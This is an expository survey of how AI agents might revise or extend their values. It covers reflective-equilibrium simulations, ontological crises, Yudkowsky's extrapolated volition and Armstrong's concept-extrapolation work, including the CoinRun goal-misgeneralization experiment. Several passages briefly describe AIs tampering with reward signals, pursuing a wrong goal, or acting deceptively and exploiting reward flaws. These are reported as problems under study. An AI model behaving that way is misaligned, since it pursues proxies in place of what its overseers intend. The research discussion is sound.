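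In one of the paper's examples, the agent can choose between two rival principles, 1 and 2, and starts out accepting five other sentences, 3 to 7, which we can think of as verdicts. Principle 1 implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and the opposite of 6. Principle 2 implies verdicts 5, 6 and 7 and the opposite of 4. The weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The process then runs as follows, with scores calculated from the formulas above:

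1. The agent adopts a theory consisting of principle 2 and verdict 3, for a score of 0.970. Principle 1 with verdict 7 would do equally well, so the program chooses between them at random.
2. It brings its commitments into line with this theory, which means reversing verdict 4. The score rises to 0.987.
3. It removes verdict 3 from the theory, leaving one principle, and the score rises to 0.991.
4. It stops accepting verdict 3 as well, since the theory no longer implies it. The score rises to 0.992 and the process ends.

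Principle 2 does not contradict verdict 3. The agent gave up that verdict only because its single principle was unrelated to it, and gained about 0.001 by doing so. If we swap the weights on systematicity and faithfulness and start again from the same five verdicts and initial theory, the agent keeps all five verdicts and both parts of the theory, even though principle 2 contradicts verdict 4. It has kept its values but failed to reach equilibrium, because equilibrium in this model requires the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

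The choice between two states that both look reasonable can also depend on the weights. Suppose the care assistant is comparing state U, which has the single principle of promoting wellbeing, with state P, which has four principles about honesty, pain, refusals and promises. The scores below are illustrative.

| | State U (one principle) | State P (four principles) |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1.0 | 0.95 |
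| Systematicity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| Total with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.715 | 0.878 |

The model's formula would give a theory with one principle a systematicity score of 1.0, but using that score would not change the winner in either row. If the weight on account stays at 0.35, U wins whenever the weight on systematicity is more than about 0.30. Two assistants who agree about every fact and argument in Marta's case could therefore still end up with different values if they weight systematicity differently.

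The same formula does not penalize a principle for being long or complicated. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool of candidates, but then whoever chooses the pool has already decided part of what counts as simple.

The researchers also discuss how to set the weights. Reflective equilibrium may require particular weights, or the weights may depend on the topic or be up to the agent. If they are up to the agent, the method could describe many ways of changing one's mind but would provide little guidance. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an encyclopedia entry, takes roughly this last view, since it has the agent choose each revision by what seems most likely to be true on due consideration. A further question is whether any choice of weights could be more than a preference.

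This helps with the old complaint, shared by Brandt, that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and philosophers who use the method disagree about that weight. Catherine Elgin gives reasonable starting commitments a presumption in their favor, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a moral conversion, in which a person abandons their starting beliefs and gives them no special weight.

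### Whether different starting points converge

Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium and whether people's initial judgments affect where they end up, but he thought it useless to speculate. The formal model allows a limited answer. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, using the small set of sentences in the example above. In 95 percent of runs, the agent reached a state with the highest possible score for its starting point. In three quarters of those runs, the agent's theory implied all of its commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 percent and 65 percent.

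Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 sets of logical connections among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. The program weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium. Of these, 77 percent led to only one, so an agent's starting commitments usually determined which equilibrium it reached, even though the program broke ties at random.

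Two agents with different starting points agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent reached exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27 percent) reached the same one. Many of the others still became easier to reconcile. The share of pairs whose commitments were logically compatible rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end.

Freivogel also tested the charge that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of connections, the program tried all 2,186 possible starting points. A median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but these ended in only about 22 different states. This counts against the strongest form of the charge, that there could be as many equilibria as starting points. Yet for every sentence in all 30 sets, some agent ended up accepting it and another accepting its negation. Freivogel thinks this is tolerable because the simulated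 agents never meet, and agents who learned of such a disagreement would have reason to reconsider.

The results also depend on the weights. Freivogel chose the main set because it was good at producing full equilibria, then repeated the study with other sets.

| Weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs that reach the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, start to end | Median number of end states |
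|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because different starting points reach a full equilibrium under different weights. Still, agents in the first row, which gave systematicity the most weight, ended in the fewest states, and those in the last row, which gave it the least, ended in the most. Freivogel attributes this to systematicity ruling out many theories the agents could otherwise adopt. Agents that strongly prefer simple theories may therefore become more alike, but that is not evidence that they have found the right theory. Even in the first row, about two thirds of pairs ended in different states.

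Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) got less encouraging results from a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Even though they guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how the agents deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

One response to such results is to accept that more than one view can be justified. Scanlon recommends first looking for the source of the disagreement, which might be a starting judgment, a later revision, or a principle that only one person considered. If this doesn't reveal a mistake, Scanlon thinks the two views may be equally justified, and that this would be pluralism, not relativism. That may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know which beliefs are reasonable, but a developer who wants to know what an AI system will value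 after reflection still has to find out where the system started and how it weighs simplicity.

Reflection may have no endpoint to predict. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, suggested that a person's final moral views might depend on the order in which they considered the arguments. It also suggested that the person might never settle, and might keep moving between several positions as they revisited old arguments. The agent in Beisbart and colleagues' model must eventually settle, but only because the researchers fixed its weights, its sentences and the logical connections between them.

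The fixed sentences also limit how far the simulated agents can extend their concepts. An agent that starts with verdicts 3, 4 and 5 adopts principle 1 and then rejects sentence 6, on which it had no view before. But sentence 6 was in the pool from the start, and its meaning never changed. Once Marta has been copied, "this patient has refused" has several possible readings. The care assistant would have to add these readings to the pool before comparing them, and the model has no step for adding sentences.

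## Goals that lose their meaning when the world model changes, 2004 to 2020

The care assistant's trouble with the word "refused" is one case of a general problem. An agent that adopts a better world model predicts events more accurately. But if the new model lacks the features that the agent's goal refers to, the agent can no longer tell which events count toward its goal. Concept extrapolation developed as an answer to this problem.

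### Extrapolating a person's wishes

An early proposal relied on idealized versions of people to reinterpret human goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

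This case is easy because Fred only has to correct a belief about boxes, and "diamond" still means the same to him after he corrects it. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what he would want an AI to do. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. His wishes apply to things outside his ontology, but someone has to work out how they apply.

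Yudkowsky expected such extrapolations to be unreliable and named three measures of the problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, "spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. He thought the AI should need more certainty to impose something than to prevent something. For example, if our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in filling their lives with them. If spread and muddle were too high, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

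The proposal is neutral between the two accounts of how agents revise their values. Fred's wiser self might have replaced his values with one principle, or kept them and extended them case by case. Yudkowsky called the procedure that turns Fred's mind into Fred's extrapolated wishes "something complicated" and did not specify it.

### De Blanc's two models

In 2011, de Blanc tried to write part of that procedure as mathematics. In one example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. De Blanc objected to avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings or a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes, because designers care about what happens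 in the world and an agent rewarded for a signal may tamper with it.

The construction treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the machine moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The moves and readings can be random. A matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving between states under action *x*, and a matrix A lists the probabilities of each reading in each state. The old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same possible actions and readings.

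A matrix φ translates new states into old ones. Each of its columns takes one new state and gives a probability for every old state. The agent can then value a new state *j* at the average utility of the old states it translates to:

U₁(*j*) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U₀(*i*)

The agent still needs a way to choose φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone had called their states. If the models had identical structures, φ should simply match each state with its counterpart. To get as close to this as possible, the method also looks for a matrix φ⁻¹ that translates old states into new ones, although it need not be a true inverse of φ. It tests a candidate pair as follows:

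1. Translate a new state into the old model with φ.
2. Predict the result of an action in the old model.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The method runs the same test in the opposite direction and also checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a correct distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, this is

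D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that *p* makes likely. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of the columns. The best pair minimizes the total:

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other cell has 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

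A program searched for φ and φ⁻¹ from random starting values, making small changes that reduced the total mismatch. Different runs got stuck at different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten. The table gives the resulting translation. The goal in its last column, to stand in the second cell from the left, is not from the paper.

| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
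|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, since only the new right end gets a utility of 1. The translation is much worse in the middle. If the agent steps left from new cell 3, φ maps its starting position to old cell 2 or 3, and a step left in the old model leads to old cell 1 or 2. Translating back gives probabilities of about 51 percent for new cell 1, 35 percent for new cell 2 and 13 percent for new cell 3. In the new model the agent is certain to reach cell 2, so this one prediction adds log(1/0.355) to the total mismatch, or about 1.04 with natural logarithms.

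The right end was an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. The second cell is harder. If the designer chose it because it is next to the left end, the agent should stand in new cell 2. But the old second cell was also two steps from the right end, a position that new cell 3 occupies in the longer corridor. The method gives new cells 2 and 3 utilities of 1 and 0.503, so a maximizing agent goes to cell 2. This choice reflects the best match between the two models' structures, regardless of the designer's reason for choosing the old cell. Even for the right-end goal, de Blanc allowed, with some strain, that the agent might stop one step short of the end because the corridor was longer than expected.

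In the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complained that people who describe such crises usually pick cases where it is fairly obvious what humans would want. This is true of de Blanc's corridor example. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped that others would study how humans solve the same problem.

### Whether people have the same problem

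In 2012, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, considered how the problem applies to humans. He illustrated it with an imagined robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's goal refers to the coins, furniture and people in its world model. When a prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics, the goal can't process the new inputs, and the robot crashes.

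Dai thought that people's everyday models resemble the robot's. In these models, the world consists of oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and pain is a label attached to a person. People can be selfish just by treating the thing labeled "me" differently. An agent that models the world as particles would need a detailed description of which particles it is made of before it could be selfish in this way.

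Yet people learn physics without losing their values. Dai thought this was because they keep their old ontology and values and use physics only in the limited situations where it improves their predictions, so they never have to decide which particle movements count as pain. This approach fails in Marta's case, and Dai doubted that it would keep working in a future where people could copy themselves many times or merge their minds. Dai also took seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, and that some human values would have no meaning in an accurate model.

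One reader replied that people do not face any such crisis now. People disagree about when a fetus can feel pain, for example, but the reader thought a gradual answer was good enough. Dai and the reader differ partly about timing, since Dai was mostly worried about minds that do not exist yet. Severe crises are also hard to find in the past. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai considered this a mild case at most, because someone who stops believing in God still has a world of people and objects in which most of their other values make sense.

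Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value, so someone who valued subjective experience should still value it after discovering that people are made of parts. Arbital presents this as a claim about what agents should do, which leaves open whether they actually will.

Another response is to deny that goals have to be about particles. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that a rational agent can have preferences about events, such as a patient being in pain, without needing a utility function that assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. Such an agent doesn't have to translate every goal into physics. The care assistant would still have to decide which events count as a refusal by Marta.

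### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more general framework in 2020 and introduced the term model splintering. Armstrong wanted to compare one imperfect model with the next directly, without first describing an ideal model that both approximate. As *Technical model refinement formalism* defines it, a model has three parts:

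M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, each with a range of possible values. E is the set of environments the model covers, each described by those features. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others.

For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. Q comes from the ideal gas law, which determines any one of these features from the other three. It implies that one mole of any gas in a one-liter container at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres. A newer model might describe atoms bouncing in the container. Its features are different, but a map *q* can translate its environments into the old ones by averaging over the atoms' motion and ignoring whatever the old model had no features for. Many arrangements of atoms correspond to a single ideal-gas environment.

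The agent can check whether the new model, translated back in this way, makes the same predictions as the old one. If the atoms take up no room and do not attract one another, it does. The ideal gas law still holds for averages, and the agent has only added detail. Armstrong calls this a pure refinement in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

Real atoms take up room and attract one another, to a degree that depends on the gas. The van der Waals equation allows for this and predicts about 25.2 atmospheres for helium in the same container, but about 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The new model splits one environment of the old model into two, and the old prediction was wrong for both, so the agent has both refined and corrected its model. In *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong describes most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement in the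 probabilities, and admits that the mathematics handles the improvement less well. *Generalised models*, another post on the framework, extends it to models that correspond only imperfectly. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* points out that all such comparisons assume both models describe the same external world.

To carry a goal across, the agent needs a new reward function R* that agrees with the old function R wherever the old one applied:

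R*(*e**) = R(*q*(*e**)), for every new environment *e** that has an old counterpart *q*(*e**)

This condition requires the agent to keep all its old verdicts on familiar cases. A systematizing assistant that reverses 30 of its 200 old verdicts would break it 30 times. But the condition doesn't constrain the agent in environments without an old counterpart, such as Marta's case.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a factory that handles only red cubes and blue eggs. Suppose the old model records only color, and the agent's reward is the number of red objects. The new model also records shape. Counting red objects and counting cubes give the same total for everything the factory has handled so far, and so does any weighted average of the two. A blue cube would be worth 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A rule that counts every red object except one particular cube arriving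 tomorrow would also fit the past equally well.

Armstrong excludes rules like the last one by considering only "natural" extensions, meaning roughly simple ones. The goal splinters unless there is exactly one natural extension. An extrapolating agent therefore also needs some preference for simplicity. It uses this preference to choose among extensions that preserve all its old verdicts, whereas a systematizing agent may give up verdicts for a simpler principle.

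### One successor or several

Some concepts have an obvious successor when the theory around them changes. In Newton's physics, an object's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration. Relativity changed that theory because the speed of light turned out to be the same for every observer. Armstrong told AXRP that there was still really only one way to carry such a concept over, but added that the change may look simpler in hindsight because physicists may have discarded alternatives. For a time, many physicists used a "relativistic mass" that increases with speed, alongside the rest mass that does not. Armstrong's 2020 list of splintered features also includes inertial mass in general relativity, so whether the concept has an obvious successor depends on which theories one compares and which successors one accepts as natural.

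Before thermometers, people judged heat mostly by how it felt. That early concept of temperature has two successors. One is the physicist's temperature, which Armstrong defines as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, or how much energy a system gains for each small increase in its entropy. The other is the sensation of heat, which neuroscience and psychology study. The two usually agree, since people generally feel colder when the air around them cools.

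Suppose the care assistant has also learned to keep patients warm, then meets a shivering patient with a temperature of 39.5°C. The patient is already too warm if warmth means body temperature, but needs a blanket if it means feeling warm. Both meanings are simple and fit nearly every case the assistant learned from. De Blanc's method would choose whichever meaning made the old and new models match more closely, and Armstrong's definitions would classify the goal as splintered. Neither formalism determines which kind of warmth the assistant should care about. Armstrong looks for ways to make that choice in his later work on concept extrapolation.

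## Concept extrapolation as a method for AI, 2021 to 2026

The care assistant whose feverish patient is shivering has two good readings of "warm", and must act on one of them or find a course of action that suits both. Armstrong worked on this practical problem over the next few years, much of the time with Rebecca Gorman at Aligned AI, an Oxford company that hoped to sell some of the resulting methods.

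### Two problems and two solutions

Armstrong and Gorman use four terms:

- Model splintering happens when features or concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another.
- Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a value, goal, preference or reward function invalid.
- Concept extrapolation carries a feature or concept across such a break, so that it still applies in the new model.
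- Value extrapolation is the special case in which the agent carries across a value, goal, preference or reward function.

Concept extrapolation is meant to solve model splintering, and value extrapolation to solve value splintering.

Franklin and colleagues give the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Heart surgery separated these features, and so splintered both the concept of death and the goal of any AI that tries to prevent deaths. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who had recovered. Doctors extended the concept by redefining death as brain death, and they would have to extend it again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

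Franklin and colleagues think that every concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features like this one. If so, splintering is common but often trivial. Armstrong said on AXRP that a car in a new color and a revolution in physics lie on one continuum, and that there is only one sensible way to extend the concept of a car to the new color.

One reader asked what these terms added to "underspecification", the machine-learning term for cases where training could have produced many models that predict about equally well. The terms about values seem to add the most, because an AI may correct its understanding of the world without correcting its goal. The police AI would do this if it learned all about transplants but kept counting stopped hearts.

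### Forming several readings and choosing among them

The method has three steps. First, the agent detects that features it had treated as one no longer occur together. Then it forms several candidate versions of its goal that all fit what it learned in training. Finally, it chooses one, asks a person, or acts in a way that does reasonably well by all of them.

Ordinary machine learning usually skips the second step, since training produces a single model. In principle an agent could start with a probability for every possible goal, but its designers would have to list those goals in advance. Armstrong wanted the agent to form new candidate goals when a new situation made them relevant.

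Even unlabeled data about the new situation can help. Armstrong explained this on the AXRP podcast with a program that learns from images of two digits, one above the other. Every training image shows either two zeros, with the label "zero", or two ones, with the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could also sort the images by the upper left curve of the top zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. The labels cannot narrow down the choice, because all of these features predict them perfectly.

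Now the program receives unlabeled images, many of which show a zero above a one or a one above a zero. The top and bottom digits no longer always match, but each digit is still intact, so the two candidates worth forming are "classify by the top digit" and "classify by the bottom digit". If the new images had joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the program would have needed different candidates.

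The new images do not reveal which candidate the designers wanted. Similarly, the care assistant could learn from Marta's two copies that "the one who said no" and "the one who owns the body" are separate features before anyone told it whose refusal counted. It could not have learned this from ordinary patients, even thousands of them. But the assistant may not form separate readings of features that have always occurred together in everything it has seen or imagined.

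Once the agent has its candidate goals, it can be cautious by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their rewards. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns from videos of happy people, so its goal might be to make people happy or to make videos of happy people. Let *H* be the number of happy people and *V* the number of videos. Suppose making a video takes 1 unit of resources, making a person happy takes 100, and the AI has 1,000 units (these figures are invented).

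- If it maximizes *H* + *V*, it makes 1,000 videos and helps nobody.
- If it maximizes log *H* + log *V*, it spends half its budget on each, and ends up with 500 videos and 5 happy people.

The second AI wastes half its resources, but it does not neglect people altogether. It is still a maximizer with an unbounded goal, and its caution changes how it divides its effort but gives it no reason to stop.

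Armstrong described this rule as a placeholder for better ones, and regarded asking a person as a stopgap for AI systems much less capable than humans. Armstrong considered it harder to get the right reading onto the list at all. If an AI's list includes both happy people and videos of happy people, its designers have already done most of the work.

### Smiling faces and misplaced coins

Aligned AI started with image classification because it was easy to experiment on, and released a benchmark called HappyFaces in 2022. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabeled images contain all four combinations of face and word. A program has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that reads the expression and one that reads the text.

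The task gets harder when conflicting images are rare. The benchmark's "mix rate" is the share of unlabeled images in which the face and the word disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Aligned AI's best results were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent. A program that based both of its answers on the text would score 0.75, since it would always be right about the text and right about the expression half the time. The company compared its method with DivDis, an existing algorithm that trains one network to give several answers and penalizes answers that are too closely related. DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50 percent.

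One reader thought the task was more about sorting images into groups than handling unfamiliar situations. A program could divide the unlabeled images into four clusters, match two of them to the labeled images, and assign the other two to the labels in both possible ways. Programmers also know in advance that there are exactly two features to find. Armstrong acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that this number reflects a human judgment about which features are important.

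Aligned AI then moved on to agents. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents tended to miss it and carry on to the wall. Throughout training, going right had earned the same rewards as getting the coin.

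Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested whether an agent could recover the intended goal without receiving any reward in the new levels. They used Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and recorded which situations brought a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards there.
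3. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin.
4. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

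The researchers compared both versions with a standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and with a baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

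The trained agents played 50,000 test levels, so luck in the choice of levels could account for only a few tenths of a point. The agents' behavior in one level also supports the result. The standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind, while the ACE agent turned back and collected it. Extra practice probably explains little of the gain, since the 100,000 additional steps were only 0.05% of the standard agent's training.

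But even the best agent missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. The comparison did not include an agent trained with rewards for randomly placed coins, so we cannot tell how many of these failures came from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava. ACE is also proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues describe its inputs and outputs but not how it forms its candidates, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce.

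This particular failure has a simpler fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Such training works if developers know which features might separate and can reward the agent in varied cases. ACE is meant for separations that developers did not foresee, although the researchers arranged the separation in this experiment themselves.

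### Why values may be harder to generalize than facts

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject in a series of posts on "value generalization", an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have seen. He proposed a research program and called early results promising, but reported no new measurements.

Armstrong (2026) argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that extending values is strictly harder than extending factual concepts. An AI with a bad concept of heat will make bad predictions and can replace the concept, just as scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. But an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering just because its new physics doesn't use it. With unlimited observations and computing power, an AI could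 answer every factual question, but its observations would not determine its moral choices. Ross had noted that moral theorists cannot appeal to sense-experience as scientists can, and Armstrong thinks AI designers face the same problem.

An AI that extends people's values can be checked against their judgment only where they have already made up their minds. The person who chose between the two CoinRun images knew the answer, so the researchers could test ACE against it. When Marta's copies disagree, there is no such ground truth, because nobody knows whose refusal counts.

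Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of generalization. In naive generalization, a system applies its existing categories unchanged to new cases. A classifier that has seen wolves only on snow may label a husky on snow as a wolf. In guided generalization, people watch the system and keep correcting it. In explicit generalization, the system can extend its concepts robustly by itself, and human oversight helps but is not essential.

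Armstrong wants AI systems to have the explicit kind, and models it on how people deal with novelty. People first recognize that a situation does not fit their usual concepts, then work out which concepts or features bear on it, and finally weigh these to reach a verdict. The care assistant would first need to ignore new paint on the ward but stop when one patient becomes two. It would then identify consent, ownership of the body and personal identity as relevant, and finally compare the possible readings of "refusal". An AI that could do only the first stage would still be useful, because it would stop and call for help before doing something disastrous.

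Armstrong thinks today's language models are good at the third stage and unreliable at the first two, and tried to show this with an old joke. Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that he is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid, but another listener disagrees. Armstrong asked Claude 5 Fable, a 2026 model from Anthropic, who was right.

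Claude sided with the second listener, reasoning that being small, pale or slow does not make anyone less human. It recognized the resemblance to Diogenes and suggested plucking a bird, but never considered that the fellow might be a chicken. This is one reply to one prompt, and Armstrong did not report how people answered the same question. He admits that "fellow" was misleading. A commenter also pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words to go on.

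There is also evidence that current models generalize well. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits, then tested them on more than 50 independent benchmarks outside the training data. The training improved results on over 80 percent of them, compared with models given the same amount of computing power. When the training covered only health, the models also became less deceptive and less prone to exploit flaws in their reward on tests unrelated to health. Another of Armstrong's readers suggests that models might generalize well because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and so absorb values that apply to about as many situations as people's own do.

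These results are evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what their training covered. They do not contradict Armstrong's narrower worry, because people already agree on what good behavior is in the situations that deception benchmarks cover. Armstrong has made the stronger claim that models like today's will probably never match the human ability to cope with novelty, but says that the program does not depend on this being true. If models do acquire that ability, Armstrong thinks the work becomes more urgent.

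### Objections and Armstrong's replies

Critics have asked how an agent could sort through all the possible extensions of its goal. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance. Nearly every day, the public record of Bitcoin transactions grows longer than it has ever been. This person's past behavior fits both "more money is better" and "more money is better until the record reaches a certain length, and after that less is better".

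Armstrong agreed that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but replied that the number of acceptable ones is not. If people's values were going to reverse, what they say or do should show some sign of it. Armstrong added that for every strange reading in which a value reverses, there is another in which it doubles, so an agent that averages over the readings can expect the strange ones to cancel out.

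Filan objected that a value and its opposite average to zero. Readings worth 1 and −1 do average to 0, and adding a reading worth 2 raises the average only to about 0.67. The outcome depends on which readings the agent includes and how it weights them. Logarithms would not help, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Armstrong therefore relied partly on simplicity, as in the model-splintering framework. He also considered that other human values do not suddenly reverse, and how people would probably answer if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse.

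There is also no proof that a good extension always exists, or that the method must fail. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that it is easy to construct toy worlds in which the method succeeds and others in which there are too many options and mistakes do too much harm. Any of several adequate extensions might do, since Armstrong does not think human values are fragments of one true function that an AI has to discover. Armstrong also suspects that the right candidates are fairly easy to find. An AI that learns from videos of happy people may find "make videos like these" the best fit, but "make real people happy" should still fit much better than anything about the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong called this a strong but unproven belief.

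Asking a person has its own problems. A sympathetic reader pointed out that researchers can print two pictures from an image classifier, but may have no way to display a complicated concept inside a future AI. Armstrong added in 2026 that the person who answers should be well informed and free from coercion, and that those concepts can splinter too. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion, but people would want an AI to say "do this or your child dies" if that were true and there were no time to explain.

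Another objection concerns what it means to preserve a value. One forum user argued that humans keep their values through large changes in how they see the world, and that researchers should study how people learn to do this. Armstrong was less sure that people succeed, and gave the example of contraception. People used to value something like having children and enjoying sex as a bundle, and contraception let them enjoy sex without having children. Most people today may regard this as true to the old values, but people surveyed beforehand would have given mixed answers. Armstrong concluded that people tend to decide in retrospect which of their values were the "true" ones. The forum user doubted the example, because the two desires probably came from separate kinds of past reinforcement.

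Even if Armstrong is wrong about contraception, the concession makes extrapolation harder to test as an account of human history. If people choose afterwards which old values count, they can describe almost any change as an extension of what they valued before.

The research may also unintentionally make AI more capable. To work out whether smiling is a good sign of happiness, an AI has to learn about hormones, the brain and what people report, and a method for learning such things would work for almost any goal. Armstrong accepts that the program will increase AI capabilities, and argues for doing it early, while models are weaker and easier to control. The proposal is for a company rather than an academic institute, because a company could keep dangerous results private. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property. Armstrong concedes that the board would have little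 power if employees were ready to move to another organization and continue the work there.

One commenter doubted that AI systems need a special method. The commenter argued that an AI capable of scientific research would notice that "get the coin" and "go right" were rival hypotheses and would run an experiment or ask someone, and that an AI that could not do this would be much less dangerous. Armstrong answers that an AI may know what people would want without acting on it. Scientific ability might lead an AI to the right interpretation of a goal, but something else has to make the AI adopt that interpretation.

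Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, the care assistant could have a very odd concept of refusal and still be safe, as long as it postponed Marta's operation and asked the staff. Armstrong would presumably reply that "safely" and "following instructions" also need extending to new cases. The two seem to disagree mainly about how unusual those cases will be.

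### A description of agents or a design for them

Armstrong presents concept extrapolation both as something people do and as something engineers should build. The evidence about people is mixed. One of Armstrong's examples is equality before the law, which grew out of many inconsistent feelings about fairness. Armstrong calls it a successful extrapolation, but also a "distillation" that contains far less information than those feelings and omits some of them. That sounds much like value systematization. How people extend a concept can also depend on which comparison occurs to them first, although Armstrong thinks the results are rarely disastrous.

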